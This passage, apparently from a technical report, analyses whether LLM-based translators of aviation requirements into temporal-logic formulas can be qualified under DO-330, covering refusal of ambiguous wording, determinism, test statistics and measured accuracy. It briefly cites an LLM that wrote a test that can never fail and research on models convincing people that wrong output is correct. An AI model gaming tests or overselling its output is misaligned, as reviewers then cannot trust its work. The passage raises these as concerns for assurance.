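The second row uses Newcomb and Ochoa's paraphrase of a rule on manual override, in which EMCON and HERO are operating conditions. Under the reading "only both together", the formula would allow an override during EMCON alone. An engineer who knows the system can tell in seconds which reading is correct.

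nl2spec, a research tool that Beg and colleagues include in their survey, already involves users in a similar way by letting them refine a translation step by step. Newcomb and Ochoa explain that the model returns a list of which phrase became which part of the formula, and the user corrects individual entries. But nl2spec always produces a formula, so a user in a hurry can accept it without looking at the list.

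To test the refusals, the team needs to define when a sentence is ambiguous. The simplest definition is a list of words, such as "until", "unless", "except" and "normally". A program can search for these words and output a standard question for each one, and a tester can check that it finds them all. Some of the questions will be unnecessary, and the program will miss ambiguous phrases that aren't on the list, such as "will be set to".

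The alternative is to let the model judge whether a sentence is ambiguous, and to test it on sentences that experts have labelled as clear or ambiguous. If two experts working separately write formulas that are not equivalent, and neither has made a mistake, the sentence has at least two plausible readings and the translator should ask which one is meant. Agreement is weaker evidence that a sentence is clear, because two engineers on the same project may share an assumption without noticing it.

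The operational requirements would need two limits, one on how many ambiguous sentences the translator translates anyway and one on how many clear sentences it refuses. The first limit should be much stricter, because a missed ambiguity can produce a weak formula, while an unnecessary question takes a minute or two. The second is necessary because a translator that refused every sentence would never produce a wrong formula.

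Ordinary benchmarks do not measure whether a translator asks about ambiguous requirements. Newcomb and Ochoa described one of their 15 requirements as ambiguous and difficult, yet accepted nearly all the translations of it. This was fair, since the models' task was to produce a formula. A translator with a duty to ask would have failed on that requirement each time it gave a formula instead.

Refusal fits well with the definitions of failures and responses that Pothon describes, and a version with a fixed word list would serve as an operational requirement. Refusal reduces the number of sentences that need a definition of correctness, but it does not supply that definition. A translator could combine refusal with FRET's template and refuse any requirement that has several readings or fits no pattern. Someone would still need to check whether the model rewrote the remaining sentences faithfully.

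### The same difficulty for human formalisers

Engineers who write formulas by hand have no definition of a correct translation either, and nobody asks them for operational requirements. An applicant could fairly argue that a translator should not have to meet a standard no person meets. Pothon's account of why the committee wrote DO-330 supports this argument. The committee wanted to encourage automated tools, given assurance that they are "at least as dependable as the manual processes that they are replacing".

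The manual process includes the review that DO-333 requires. A translator that is as good as an experienced engineer can therefore replace the engineer, but a reviewer still has to check its formulas. To be used without that review, the translator would have to be as dependable as the engineer and the reviewer together.

To show that, the team would have to measure both on the same requirements. Judges could compare the reviewed human formulas with the translator's, without knowing which was which, and ask the requirements' authors about every difference. This method needs no reference set written in advance, and the judges only have to decide which of two formulas is closer to what the authors meant. But it takes a lot of the authors' time, and it misses errors that both formulas share.

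The comparison must also cover everything the engineers do. *FRETting about Requirements* reports that formalising English requirements often takes a long time because they contain contradictions and ambiguities, which the people formalising them found and discussed with the industrial partner. The Forum for Aeronautical Software explains that the operational requirements have to cover each process the tool replaces. A translator that returns only formulas replaces just part of the engineers' work, even if every formula is right, so the team would need to assign the rest to somebody or require the translator to report the problems too.

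## Development evidence for a trained model

A team that needs only TQL-5 can test its translator as a black box once it has operational requirements. At TQL-4 and stricter levels, the assessor also examines how the developers built the tool. Engineers can develop the ordinary program around the language model to any level of DO-330 if they are willing to pay for the work. The model itself is a fairly short program and a file of billions of learned numbers, called weights. The weights determine what the model writes and usually come from an outside laboratory.

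The opacity of a model's weights is a smaller obstacle at TQL-4 and TQL-5, because the applicant needs traceable source code only at TQL-3 or stricter. Under the DO-178C criteria, a translator needs TQL-3 or stricter only if its unverified formulas become requirements for software at Level A, B or C. If the formulas go only to a model checker, TQL-4 is the strictest level that can apply.

### Tracing a requirement into the weights

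In a conventional code generator, each translation rule has its own requirement, design element and lines of code. If a test fails, the developer follows these links to find and fix the faulty lines. A reviewer can also check which requirement any line serves, which exposes functions that nobody asked for.

The ordinary program around the model can provide such links. For example, the requirement "reject a sentence that gives a time in seconds" traces to a few lines of code. The requirement "put a G in front of every formula that must hold throughout operation" does not trace to any part of the model, because nobody chose any of the weights in order to produce a G. The laboratory produced the weights by training the network on enormous amounts of text, repeatedly adjusting them so that it predicted the next piece of text better.

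EASA's discussion paper for the September conference acknowledges that learned behaviour may be hard to describe fully through the "flow-down of requirements" used for conventional systems. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the identical Indian edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, lists "non-separability of particular system behaviour" among the problems of verifying AI. Engineers therefore cannot take out the part of a translator that handles "until", correct it and put it back. They can reword the prompt or train the model further, but either change may also alter the translation of sentences that don't contain "until".

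Presenting the weights as data instead of code would not make them any easier for an applicant to verify. DO-178C lets the team separately verify parameter data, a file of values that configures a program. This works for something like a table of wheel sizes, because somebody can look up the correct value of every entry, but a single weight has no correct value.

### What a design review would establish

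The developers of a language model can document its architecture, including how the program splits text into tokens, how many layers the network has, what each layer computes, and how the program chooses the next token from the last layer's scores. For models with public weights, much of this information is also public. A reviewer could compare the document with the code and might find defects, such as a program that silently cuts off the end of a long prompt.

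The same architecture works equally well for a model that translates requirements and one that writes poems, and before training, when its weights are random numbers, it produces gibberish. Even a flawless design review therefore cannot show whether the translator will drop an "always" operator.

### Full coverage from one sentence

The coverage criteria of TQL-3 to TQL-1 are easy to satisfy for a language model, and for that reason they reveal little. Most of the work in a layer has the form

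y = f(Wx + b),

where x is a list of numbers that represents the text so far, W is a table of weights, b is another list of learned numbers, and f is a simple fixed function. In code, this is a loop around a line such as

total = total + weight[i] × input[i].

Translating the braking requirement once runs that line billions of times and probably executes nearly every other statement in the model's program, except those that handle errors and unusual settings. If the engineers swap in different weights, for a model of the same size that always leaves out the G, translating the requirement executes the same statements and the coverage report looks the same.

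A conventional translator has separate code for "until" and "always", so a statement that is never executed during testing indicates an untested feature. Statement coverage cannot identify untested features in a network in the same way, because no statement in the network is specific to "until".

Requiring tests of every decision does not help much either. The program chooses between starting the formula with "G" and starting it with "alarm" by comparing the scores of the possible next tokens. Any two sentences with different translations will make such a comparison come out both ways, but whether it comes out correctly for a particular sentence depends on the scores, which depend on the weights.

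Researchers have proposed measuring coverage inside the network instead, for example by counting how many of its neurons, the units that make up each layer, become active during the tests. A low count could mean that the test sentences are too much alike. But no requirement states what an individual neuron should do, so testers cannot tell whether any neuron behaved correctly, even if all of them were active.

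Coverage of the model's program is still useful for finding ordinary programming errors, but it cannot replace tests on a large variety of sentences.

### Records at an outside laboratory

A language-model laboratory could in principle let authorities audit its records, as Ansys does for its code generator KCG. An audit could confirm that a particular file of weights came from a particular training run.

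The plans and tool requirements are harder to supply, because the laboratory did not set out to build a translator. Its problem reports may not help much either. A user who receives a formula with a missing operator will probably correct it without reporting it, and the laboratory may treat any report as one imperfect answer among millions, not as a defect to track. An aircraft manufacturer that buys a few thousand translations also has little bargaining power to obtain an audit, whereas Ansys sells KCG to customers who need one.

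Using a model with public weights solves a small part of the problem, because the team can show exactly which weights it used. The team still cannot show how the laboratory produced them.

### Explaining a single formula

Interpretability research tries to find out why a network produces its output, so it might be considered as a substitute for design documents. In *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, a presentation on space and aviation software, Seres (2025) describes language models as still a black box, but one for which two methods, LIME and SHAP, give local explanations of individual predictions.

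LIME changes an input many times, for example by deleting words, and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the output. SHAP divides the credit for an output among the parts of the input, using a formula from game theory. Suppose that a team wants to know why its translator put a G in front of the braking formula, and looks at just two words of the requirement. The table shows invented probabilities of a G when the other words stay in place:

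| Words kept | Probability of a G |
|---|---|
| Neither "When" nor "shall" | 0.2 |
| Only "When" | 0.6 |
| Only "shall" | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.9 |

SHAP takes the average of what each word adds across the two orders in which the words could be put back. "When" adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes after "shall", so its share is 0.45. "Shall" adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes after "when", so its share is 0.25. The two shares add up to the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.9.

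This could help engineers find faults. If the G depended mainly on the name of a signal, they would have good reason to worry. But the result applies to one sentence and doesn't show whether the translator would also produce a G if the requirement began with "On receipt of". It also describes only how the output varies with the input, whereas a design document has to explain how the tool computes the output.

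Other researchers look for patterns of activity in the network that correspond to a recognisable concept. They then strengthen or suppress a pattern and see whether the output changes as expected. Such an experiment could show that a model has some internal representation of "at all times" and that the G in its output depends on it. Evidence at TQL-3 would have to describe everything that contributes to a translation, in a form that a reviewer can compare with the tool requirements. Current methods explain only parts of a model's behaviour, usually on selected inputs.

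EASA's concept paper on machine learning (Issue 2, March 2024) sets a more modest aim for explanations, which is to help developers recognise where in the range of inputs a model performs poorly. Interpretability could already do this for a translator by suggesting which kinds of sentence need more tests.

### Assurance of data and training

In the same paper, EASA argues that existing development assurance methods do not cover learning, and proposes "learning assurance" to fill the gap. The developer has to show, with adequate confidence, that errors in the learning process have been corrected, so that the trained component meets its requirements at a specified level of performance. The component must also generalise to inputs it has not encountered before and remain robust under all foreseeable conditions.

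EASA draws the process as a W, because it adds a second V to the usual V of development and verification. The component in question contains the model together with the conventional software before and after it, which is a fair description of a specification translator. If a developer applied the process to a translator, it would go roughly like this:

1. Write the requirements for the component, including its performance, for example "at most one weak formula in 1,000 sentences".
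2. Define the operational design domain, which is the range of conditions in which the model has to work. For a camera, this includes brightness and contrast. For a translator, it could include the length of a sentence, the number of signals, the depth of nested conditions, and constructions such as "until" and "unless".
3. Collect data that represents the whole domain, and divide it into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
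4. Train the model, and use the validation set to choose between candidates.
5. Measure the chosen model on the test set, and again after converting it to the form in which it will run.
6. Have the data and the training verified independently, and test the complete component against its requirements.

The operational design domain partly replaces the traceability used for conventional software. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post by mefby on EASA's next issue of the paper, reports that EASA calls the domain a "proxy" for traceability. The developer cannot trace a trained model's output to a rule, but can show that the input was within the declared limits.

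Measurable parameters describe a model's input domain less well for language than for camera images. Two requirements can have the same length, number of signals and grammar, and differ only in that one contains an ambiguous "will be set to". EASA accepts that developers will have to define some parameters by meaning, and a translator would need many of those.

The emphasis on data makes sense because, as the Indian edition of TR 5469 explains, training reinforces common behaviour and can steer a model away from behaviour that is real but less frequent. The "weak until" operator (W) may be such a case. Introductions to LTL normally cover U, and many never mention W, so a model could easily learn to translate every "until" as U. A developer who controlled the training data could add more examples with W.

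EASA will initially not accept machine learning in aircraft components at Levels A and B, and accepts unsupervised learning, in which the data has no labels, only at Level D. One reason it gives is the limited experience with its proposals. These limits apply to models that run on the aircraft, but a translator's weights also influence Level A software if a synthesiser generates that software from the translator's unreviewed formulas. An authority that refuses learned components at Level A would probably want a good reason to accept this arrangement.

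EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper in June for comment by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI, and systems that act with little or no human involvement. Issue 02 left language models for later. According to mefby, the new issue covers them and allows off-the-shelf models, with strict limits on criticality and careful evaluation of their performance. If the final text keeps this allowance, it could help applicants who did not train their own model.

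The concept papers are not binding, but EASA has begun to turn them into rules. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published in November 2025, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base this work on Issue 02, so the proposal is unlikely to contain much about language models. According to Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*, a second proposal, due in 2026, is to apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

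EASA also expects to refine its methods of compliance as industry standards progress. One of these is ED-324, the standard on ELISA's list that the European standards body EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE are writing together.

### AI in the vehicle and AI on the engineer's desk

Most of these documents cover AI that operates in or around an aircraft, whereas a specification translator stays on an engineer's computer, so the two need different evidence. A model that detects other aircraft must be right within a fraction of a second, and nobody can review each output before the aircraft reacts. An engineer can spend a week examining one translated formula. But an error in that formula can end up in every vehicle of a fleet, and the vehicles do not run the translator, so monitoring it would not help.

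EASA treats learning assurance and tool qualification separately. In *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller presents a plan for 2024 to 2027 with separate lines of work for Issue 03, the rulemaking and "AI-based tools". The risk-based filter described earlier belongs to the work on tools. A translator's developer can borrow ideas from learning assurance, but should not expect compliance with it to count as tool qualification.

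The automotive documents make a similar separation. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI elements in on-board vehicle systems. Its committee considers it impossible to set detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk for every application, so each project has to construct its own assurance argument. The guidance corresponds to levels A1, A2 and C of the classification in TR 5469, but not to B1 and B2, where Validas places AI used for development.

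ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on confidence in the tools used to build AI models. If a car maker trains a pedestrian detector, the clause covers the software that runs the training, but it does not obviously cover the translator that turned the detector's requirements into formulas.

TR 5469 covers both situations in general terms. When developers cannot show directly that an AI system complies with existing safety standards, the report offers a "three-stage realization principle", whose stages are acquiring the data, deriving the model from it, and processing inputs into outputs. The developers decide which properties each stage needs and derive acceptance criteria from them. Because TR 5469 is a technical report, it informs developers but sets no requirements they could claim to have met.

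The draft ISO/IEC TS 22440 is the closest fit for a translator. The scope in BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for its second part includes the use of AI "to design, develop and verify safety-related functions". Specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together, and the draft includes an appendix, mentioned in ELISA's slides, on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

| Document | AI in the product | AI as an engineering tool |
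|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept papers and NPA 2025-07 | Yes | Separate line of work |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Yes, once published | No equivalent appendix listed by ELISA |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes, on-board systems | Only tools for building AI models |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Yes | In general terms, as classes B1 and B2 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 (draft) | Yes | Yes, with an appendix on qualification |

### Evidence for a general-purpose model

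Even if an authority accepted learning assurance for tools, a team using a general-purpose model would struggle to provide it. For example, under EASA's data objective, DA-04, developers must specify, among other things, how they can determine the origin of all the data, how people labelled it, whether it is complete and representative, and how independent the test data is from the training data.

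The team does not have the training data and usually cannot obtain a full account of it. It therefore cannot trace the data's origin, judge the labelling, or know how many engineering requirements paired with correct formulas the data contained, if any.

The team can better ensure that its test data is independent of the training data by using requirements that have never left the company, because the laboratory cannot have trained on them. Published benchmarks are not good test material because the model may have learned their answers. If the team has already sent its requirements to a hosted model, it would also have to establish what the provider did with them.

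Within the W, such a team can define the domain, measure performance and test the complete translator, but it cannot vouch for the data or the training in between. This leaves a gap because a test set contains a limited number of sentences, and evidence about the training data is meant to support the expectation that the model will also handle other sentences of the same kind.

The team could train its own model. Seres recommends independent, modular models that developers train for specific uses and verify for each use. FRET's fixed rules already make a model unnecessary for FRETISH. A program could easily use those rules to generate millions of training examples with a known origin and correct labels, but a model has to learn how engineers express the same requirements in free English. People would have to write and check a large number of those free-English examples.

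A general-purpose model can handle free English because it was trained on a large and varied body of text, but the size and variety of that text also make it impossible to document to DA-04's standard. Training the model further on the company's own examples is a sensible compromise and may make it more accurate. The team could then document this final stage of training, but the undocumented earlier stages would still affect how the model interprets a sentence.

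### Practitioners who consider it infeasible

Seres is head of product development at Astra Labs, and his presentation covers ECSS, the European standards for space projects, as well as DO-178C. He wants teams to track everything AI generates and whether someone has reviewed it. Otherwise, he argues, they would need tool qualification under DO-330, which is "currently not feasible for LLMs".

He gives no separate argument for this, but his examples show what concerns him. In one, a language model writes a test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The test calculates the expected temperature by calling the same function, so it can never fail. He also cites research in which reasoning models were very good at convincing people their output was correct. Astra Labs sells software for tracking and reviewing AI output, so his conclusion suits its business. His figures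 on what language models can do date from early 2025 and are badly out of date, but this hardly affects the argument about feasibility, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes but does not come with more development evidence.

Olivier Charrier of Wind River, which makes software for embedded systems, reached a similar conclusion at ELISA's workshop in June 2026. In his slides, he describes AI results as always approximate and a poor fit for qualification, which relies on predictable tools. He also asks how the AI was trained, whether anyone can estimate its false positives and false negatives, and whether its decision path can be explained. He wants to keep a human in the loop until the qualification standard changes.

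Both are persuasive about TQL-1 to TQL-3, but neither distinguishes between the levels. DO-330 requires no evidence about a tool's training or decision path at TQL-5. A team can estimate rates of wrong answers by testing. Of Charrier's objections, only the one about unpredictable results clearly applies at every level.

EASA's filter for AI-based tools suggests that qualification is feasible for at least some of them, contrary to the "not feasible" claim. EASA asks for some of these tools to be qualified, which would make no sense if none could be, though it leaves open how to do it.

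The updated standard that Charrier sets as a condition might help less than he hopes. A future DO-330 could accept evidence about data and training in place of traceable code. This would help a company that trains its own translator, but a team that rents a general-purpose model would have no more evidence to show an assessor than before.

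## Repeatable output and sufficient testing

Unpredictable output is the only one of the practitioners' objections that applies at every tool qualification level, even TQL-5, where an assessor looks only at what the tool does. Passing a test proves little if the translator may later return a different formula for the same sentence. The translator will also get some sentences wrong, so the team has to decide how many correct test results justify trusting the translations nobody checks.

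### The rule about deterministic tools

Under DO-178B, applicants could qualify only deterministic tools. Kornecki quotes the definition, which requires a tool to produce "the same output for the same input data" in the same environment. He points out that this does not depend on how the tool arrives at its output, so an applicant may not need evidence about the tool's internal behaviour. A language model's opacity therefore does not prevent it from meeting the definition.

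*Assessment of Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems*, the FAA research report that accompanies Kornecki's handbook, found that even some makers of conventional tools did not know how to show that a tool was deterministic. One vendor pointed to more than 6,000 models that its users had built, which had tested the tool only implicitly. Another reran old tests and compared the results. The report concludes that the determinism rule does not seem realistically testable.

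In Order 8110.49, its guidance on approving airborne software, the FAA said the strict reading was often too restrictive and relaxed the rule. It counted a tool as deterministic if the applicant can show that every possible variation of its output for a given input is correct. The Order's example is a graphical tool that stores diagrams in data tables. Users cannot control the order of the table entries, so the output can vary, but an applicant can still show that it is correct. Tools that affect the final executable program still have to meet the strict reading.

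For the braking requirement, a translator might return G(alarm → (brake W clear)) on one run and G(¬alarm ∨ (brake W clear)) on the next, where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". The two formulas are logically equivalent, so the difference would be acceptable under the Order's reading. Dropping the G would not be, and the applicant would have to show that no run can do so. This is very hard for a model that picks its output partly at random, because almost any formula has some small probability of appearing. If a synthesiser turns the formula into flight software, the stricter rule for executable programs probably applies, and even switching between equivalent formulas would count against the tool.

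Determinism still matters under DO-178C and DO-330, which the FAA's *AC 20-115D* now recognises. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020) lists the minimum information that an applicant should supply for a TQL-5 tool, including the "means to ensure the determinism of the tool", for which it cites the last paragraph of section 2.0 of DO-330. A team therefore has to address determinism even if it qualifies its translator as a black box. The FAA wrote the Order's looser reading for DO-178B, so an applicant who wants to use it should check it against that paragraph and get the authority's agreement while planning the project.

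### Why one sentence can produce two formulas

At each step, the program around a language model converts the scores of the possible next tokens into probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random. If "G", the "always" operator, has a probability of 0.9 at the start of the braking formula and "alarm" has 0.1, about one run in ten will omit the operator. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature zero, the program always takes the highest-scoring token, so the formula should be the same every time.

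In practice, a language model's output often isn't repeatable even at temperature zero, especially when the model runs on a provider's servers. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, put the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

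Differences in output start with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 again gives 1,000. But 4 + 4 gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 gives 1,010. A model adds up billions of numbers for each token. The tiny differences matter only when two tokens have almost the same score, but once the model chooses a different token, it continues from different text and the answers diverge.

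The order of additions changes mostly because of other users' requests. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the graphics processor divides up the additions. He and colleagues found that the calculation is normally repeatable for a given batch, but the batch depends on how busy the server is. They rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new version was considerably slower, but that would hardly matter to a team with a few hundred requirements to translate.

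A formula is much shorter than an answer about Feynman, so a split is less likely. However, many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a split in the reasoning can lead to a different formula.

A team can make its translator repeatable by running the model on its own computers, setting the temperature to zero, fixing the weights, the prompt, the type of processor and the version of every program involved, and using calculations whose results do not depend on the batch. With a hosted model, the load from other users is effectively part of "the same environment", and the team can neither control nor record it.

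An ordinary program could make the output repeatable much more easily by saving the first formula the model returns for each sentence and reusing it whenever that sentence comes up again. The translator would then give the same output for the same input, even if the saved formula came from the one run in ten that dropped the G.

### Repeatable and still wrong

Determinism helps testers because the translator will give the same output for a sentence in the project as it gave for that sentence in the test. It provides no evidence that the translator handles other sentences correctly. For example, a translator that returned G(brake) for every requirement would be deterministic but would get most requirements wrong.

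The definition also places no condition on sentences that differ slightly. Consider two versions of the braking requirement:

- "When the obstacle alarm is raised, the vehicle shall brake until the obstacle is cleared."
- "On receipt of an obstacle alarm, the vehicle shall brake until the obstacle is cleared."

Engineers would read the two wordings as the same requirement. A frozen model would receive them as different inputs, and it could return a formula with a G for one and without a G for the other every time. The translator would then be deterministic but inconsistent. A rule-based tool such as FRET is less exposed to this problem because it rejects wordings that it cannot parse.

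This affects routine work as well as tests. Suppose an engineer corrects a comma in a requirement after the team has reviewed its formula. The team can predict whether such an edit would change the output of a code generator, but with a language model it can find out only by translating the sentence again and comparing the formulas.

A team can test with little effort whether equivalent wordings produce equivalent formulas. It writes each test requirement in four or five equivalent ways, translates all of them, and uses a program to check that the formulas are logically equivalent. If two formulas are not equivalent, at least one is wrong, so the team can find errors without reference formulas. If all the formulas agree, they could still share the same mistake, for example if the model always translates "until" as the strong until. People also have to check that the wordings are equivalent.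 "Upon an alarm" is probably safe, but "during an alarm" changes the meaning.

### After a model update

Pothon explains that DO-330 makes it easier to move a qualified tool to a new computer by having the user verify the tool in its operational environment, separately from the developer's own tests. When somebody upgrades the workstation, only the user's part of the evidence needs renewing. A conventional code generator will nearly always produce the same code on the new machine, but a language-model translator may produce different formulas because a different processor can round differently. The team should therefore rerun its tests and compare the new formulas with the old ones.

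When a model's weights change, earlier test results do not carry over to the new model, and neither does the record of past use. An update that improves the translator on average can also introduce new errors. For example, the old model might mistranslate 8 of a project's 400 requirements and the new one only 4, but 3 of those 4 might be requirements that the old model translated correctly. Engineers who rely on their knowledge of the old model's weaknesses would then look for errors in the wrong places.

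The test material can be reused after the model is updated, since the correctness of a reference formula doesn't depend on the model. Rerunning 300 test sentences takes minutes. But if the team has adjusted its prompt to correct failures on those sentences, the results no longer show how the translator handles new ones.

The team can also compare the models directly. The new model can be wrong on a sentence only if the old model was wrong too or if the two disagree, so

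new error rate ≤ old error rate + rate of disagreement.

Suppose that tests have shown with 95% confidence that the old model's error rate is below 1%. The team then runs both models on 2,995 other sentences of the same kind, and a program that compares the two formulas for each sentence finds no differences in meaning. This shows, again with 95% confidence, that the models disagree on fewer than 0.1% of such sentences. Together, these results put the new model's error rate below 1.1% with at least 90% confidence. Nobody has to write formulas for the 2,995 sentences, which could come from the company's old requirements documents. If the models disagree on some sentences, engineers only have to examine those. The comparison has to happen while the old model is still available, and the provider of a hosted model decides how long that is.

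### How many tests are enough

If a translator mistranslates a proportion p of all requirements, the chance that it translates n randomly chosen ones correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate of p with 95% confidence, the team needs enough tests to make that chance at most 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For an error rate of 1%, this gives 298.07, so the team needs 299 tests without a failure. A translator that is wrong 1% of the time would pass all 299 only about once in twenty attempts. If one test fails, the team needs 473 tests in total.

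| Error rate to rule out | Tests needed, no failures | Tests needed, one failure | Wrong formulas among 400 at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | 0.04 |

The last column shows the effect on a project with 400 requirements. A translator that has passed 299 tests could still produce around four wrong formulas. Reducing the chance of even one wrong formula to about 4% requires an error rate of 0.01%, which takes nearly 30,000 tests to demonstrate.

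A good translator can also fail. If its true error rate is 0.1%, it will pass all 299 tests about 74% of the time, and if the rate is 0.5%, only about 22% of the time. After a failure, the team will be tempted to reword the prompt and try again. If it does this repeatedly without improving the translator, a translator with a 1% error rate has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten attempts, even with fresh sentences each time. The applicant should fix the number of tests in advance and report every attempt.

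The tests take a lot of time because people have to establish the right answers. Suppose two experts each spend half an hour on every reference formula. The smallest test would then take 299 hours and the largest more than 17 working years. Reviewing all 400 of the project's formulas, at half an hour each, would take 200 hours. For a single project of this size, checking the translator's output takes less time than collecting even weak evidence that checking is unnecessary. Testing makes more sense for a company that can reuse the same test set in many projects and for many model versions.

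### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The formula assumes that the test cases are independent and representative of the requirements the project will translate, and both assumptions are easy to violate.

If a team fills each of 30 sentence patterns with ten different sets of signal names, it has 300 tests. But if the model handles every version of a pattern in the same way, only 30 of those tests are independent, and passing all 300 shows only that the model's error rate is below about 9.5% at 95% confidence. The same reasoning applies to repeated runs. Newcomb and Ochoa tested their models on 15 requirements. Even if a model translated all 15 correctly five times in a row, this would show only that its error rate is below about 18% at the same confidence level, because the requirements were the same each time. With 75 different requirements and no failures, the upper bound would be about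 4%.

Representative cases are harder to obtain. A test set from an earlier braking system may contain few sentences with "unless", while the new project has dozens. Easy requirements may also be over-represented because the experts could agree on them. The safest source is a random sample of the project's own requirements, but this turns the test into a partial review.

Reviewing part of a small project gives little assurance about the rest. If engineers check 40 of 400 formulas, chosen at random, and find no errors, as many as 27 of the other 360 could still be wrong at 95% confidence. To be 95% confident that no wrong formula remains, they would have to check 380 of the 400.

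Neither DO-330 nor ISO 26262 specifies an acceptable error rate. A claim that fewer than one formula in 1,000 is wrong does not fit particularly well with either DO-330, which requires the tool to comply with its operational requirements, or ISO 26262's validation clause. The applicant would have to propose and justify the figure.

The figure is probably easiest to defend if it comes from the manual process that the translator replaces, which DO-330's committee used as its benchmark. If a company's engineers and reviewers together leave 0.5% of formulas wrong, the translator would need to pass 598 tests without a failure to show that it does better. But the company would first have to measure its own people's error rate, and measuring a rate that low would take a large number of formulas.

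### Errors that repeat and errors that come and go

A translator with a 1% error rate might mistranslate the same 1% of requirements on every run, or it might mistranslate any given requirement on a random 1% of runs. A test that translates each requirement once cannot distinguish these cases.

A team can largely eliminate the random errors by translating each requirement three times and keeping the formula that appears at least twice. For the result to be wrong, at least two of the three runs have to fail. If the runs are independent, the probability is at most

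3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03%. The real figure would be lower, because two failed runs only win the vote if they produce equivalent formulas. When all three formulas differ, the translator can refuse to answer.

Voting leaves the error rate at 1% for the translator that always fails on the same requirements, because all three runs return the same wrong formula. If it wrongly renders "until" as the strong until, a hundred runs would repeat the error.

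Real models probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose a model is always right on 98% of requirements and wrong half the time on the other 2%, and that its wrong answers to any given requirement agree. Its average error rate is again 1%. A majority of three runs is also wrong half the time on the difficult requirements, so voting leaves the overall rate at 1%. On a requirement that the model gets wrong 60% of the time, voting raises the error rate to about 65%. Disagreement between the runs is still a useful warning. At a 50% error rate, all three runs agree only a quarter of the time, so a translator that refuses to answer unless they are unanimous would withhold three quarters of its answers to the difficult requirements.

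This conflicts with the rule on determinism. At temperature zero, the model gives the same answer every time, right or wrong, so errors that came and went now repeat. A team that wants both varied attempts and repeatable output could keep the randomness but fix the seeds, the starting numbers from which the program generates its random draws. Three fixed seeds would give three different attempts at each sentence, and the same three whenever the team repeats the translation.

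### Measured accuracy on real requirements

The most detailed measurements come from *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, the 2025 paper on Req2LTL. Its 112 industrial requirements came from two spacecraft systems, one that turns the solar panels or the craft towards the Sun and one that manages the thrusters and fuel. Two experts independently compared each formula with the reference, and the formula counted as correct only if both accepted it. The paper also reports tests of the translators on public benchmarks about circuits, navigation and office email, where a formula had to match the reference character for character.

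| Method | Public benchmarks | Spacecraft, GPT-4o | Spacecraft, DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only, no examples | not reported | 43.8% | 34.8% |
| NL2LTL | 89.9–90.8% | 55.4% | 54.0% |
| nl2spec | 89.7–91.2% | 56.3% | 54.5% |
| NL2TL | 96.0–96.5% | 65.2% | 58.0% |
| Req2LTL | 94.5–96.7% | 88.4% | 86.6% |

The methods other than Req2LTL lost between 30 and 40 percentage points on the spacecraft requirements, although experts judging equivalence are more lenient than a character-by-character comparison. A team relying on the public results would have expected nl2spec to be wrong about one time in ten, but it was wrong nearly half the time, which shows how misleading an unrepresentative test set can be. Similar caution applies to the figure of up to 94.4% that Beg and colleagues report for another translator on public datasets of 36 and 255,000 sentence-formula pairs. The smaller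 dataset could not rule out an error rate of 8% even if every answer were right, and the larger one helps only if its sentences resemble those of the project.

GPT-4o found 98.5% of the basic statements in the spacecraft requirements even with no examples, so most of its mistakes were in how it combined them, such as leaving out an operator or flattening a nested condition. Of its 112 formulas, 100 were well formed but only 49 were correct, so a verifier would have accepted 51 wrong formulas without any error message.

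Req2LTL's fixed rules produced a well-formed formula every time, so all 13 of its wrong formulas were silent errors. The paper also tested a version without the automatic check on the model's intermediate tree. That version got 95 formulas right, against 99 for the complete tool. Of the rest, 11 were malformed and six were well formed but wrong. The check thus eliminated the malformed formulas, but silent errors rose from six to 13. These numbers are small and the difference could partly be chance, but a team should still not take perfect syntax as a sign that the translator is safer.

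Req2LTL made errors on 13 of 112 requirements, or about 12%. With so few requirements, the true error rate for similar sentences could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 19%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 date from 2024, so newer models would probably do better. But to reach 0.1%, a translator would have to make about a hundredth as many errors as Req2LTL, and even a perfect score on these 112 sentences would only show that its error rate was below about 2.6%.

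The results also don't separate dangerous errors from harmless ones. Of the two GPT-4o errors the paper prints, the one about the navigation output is stricter than the reference and the one about the two inertial modules is looser, but each counts as one wrong answer. An applicant whose translator feeds a model checker needs to know how many formulas are too weak. Future studies could easily count these by having a program check whether each wrong formula implies the reference.

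### A guarantee for translators that ask for help

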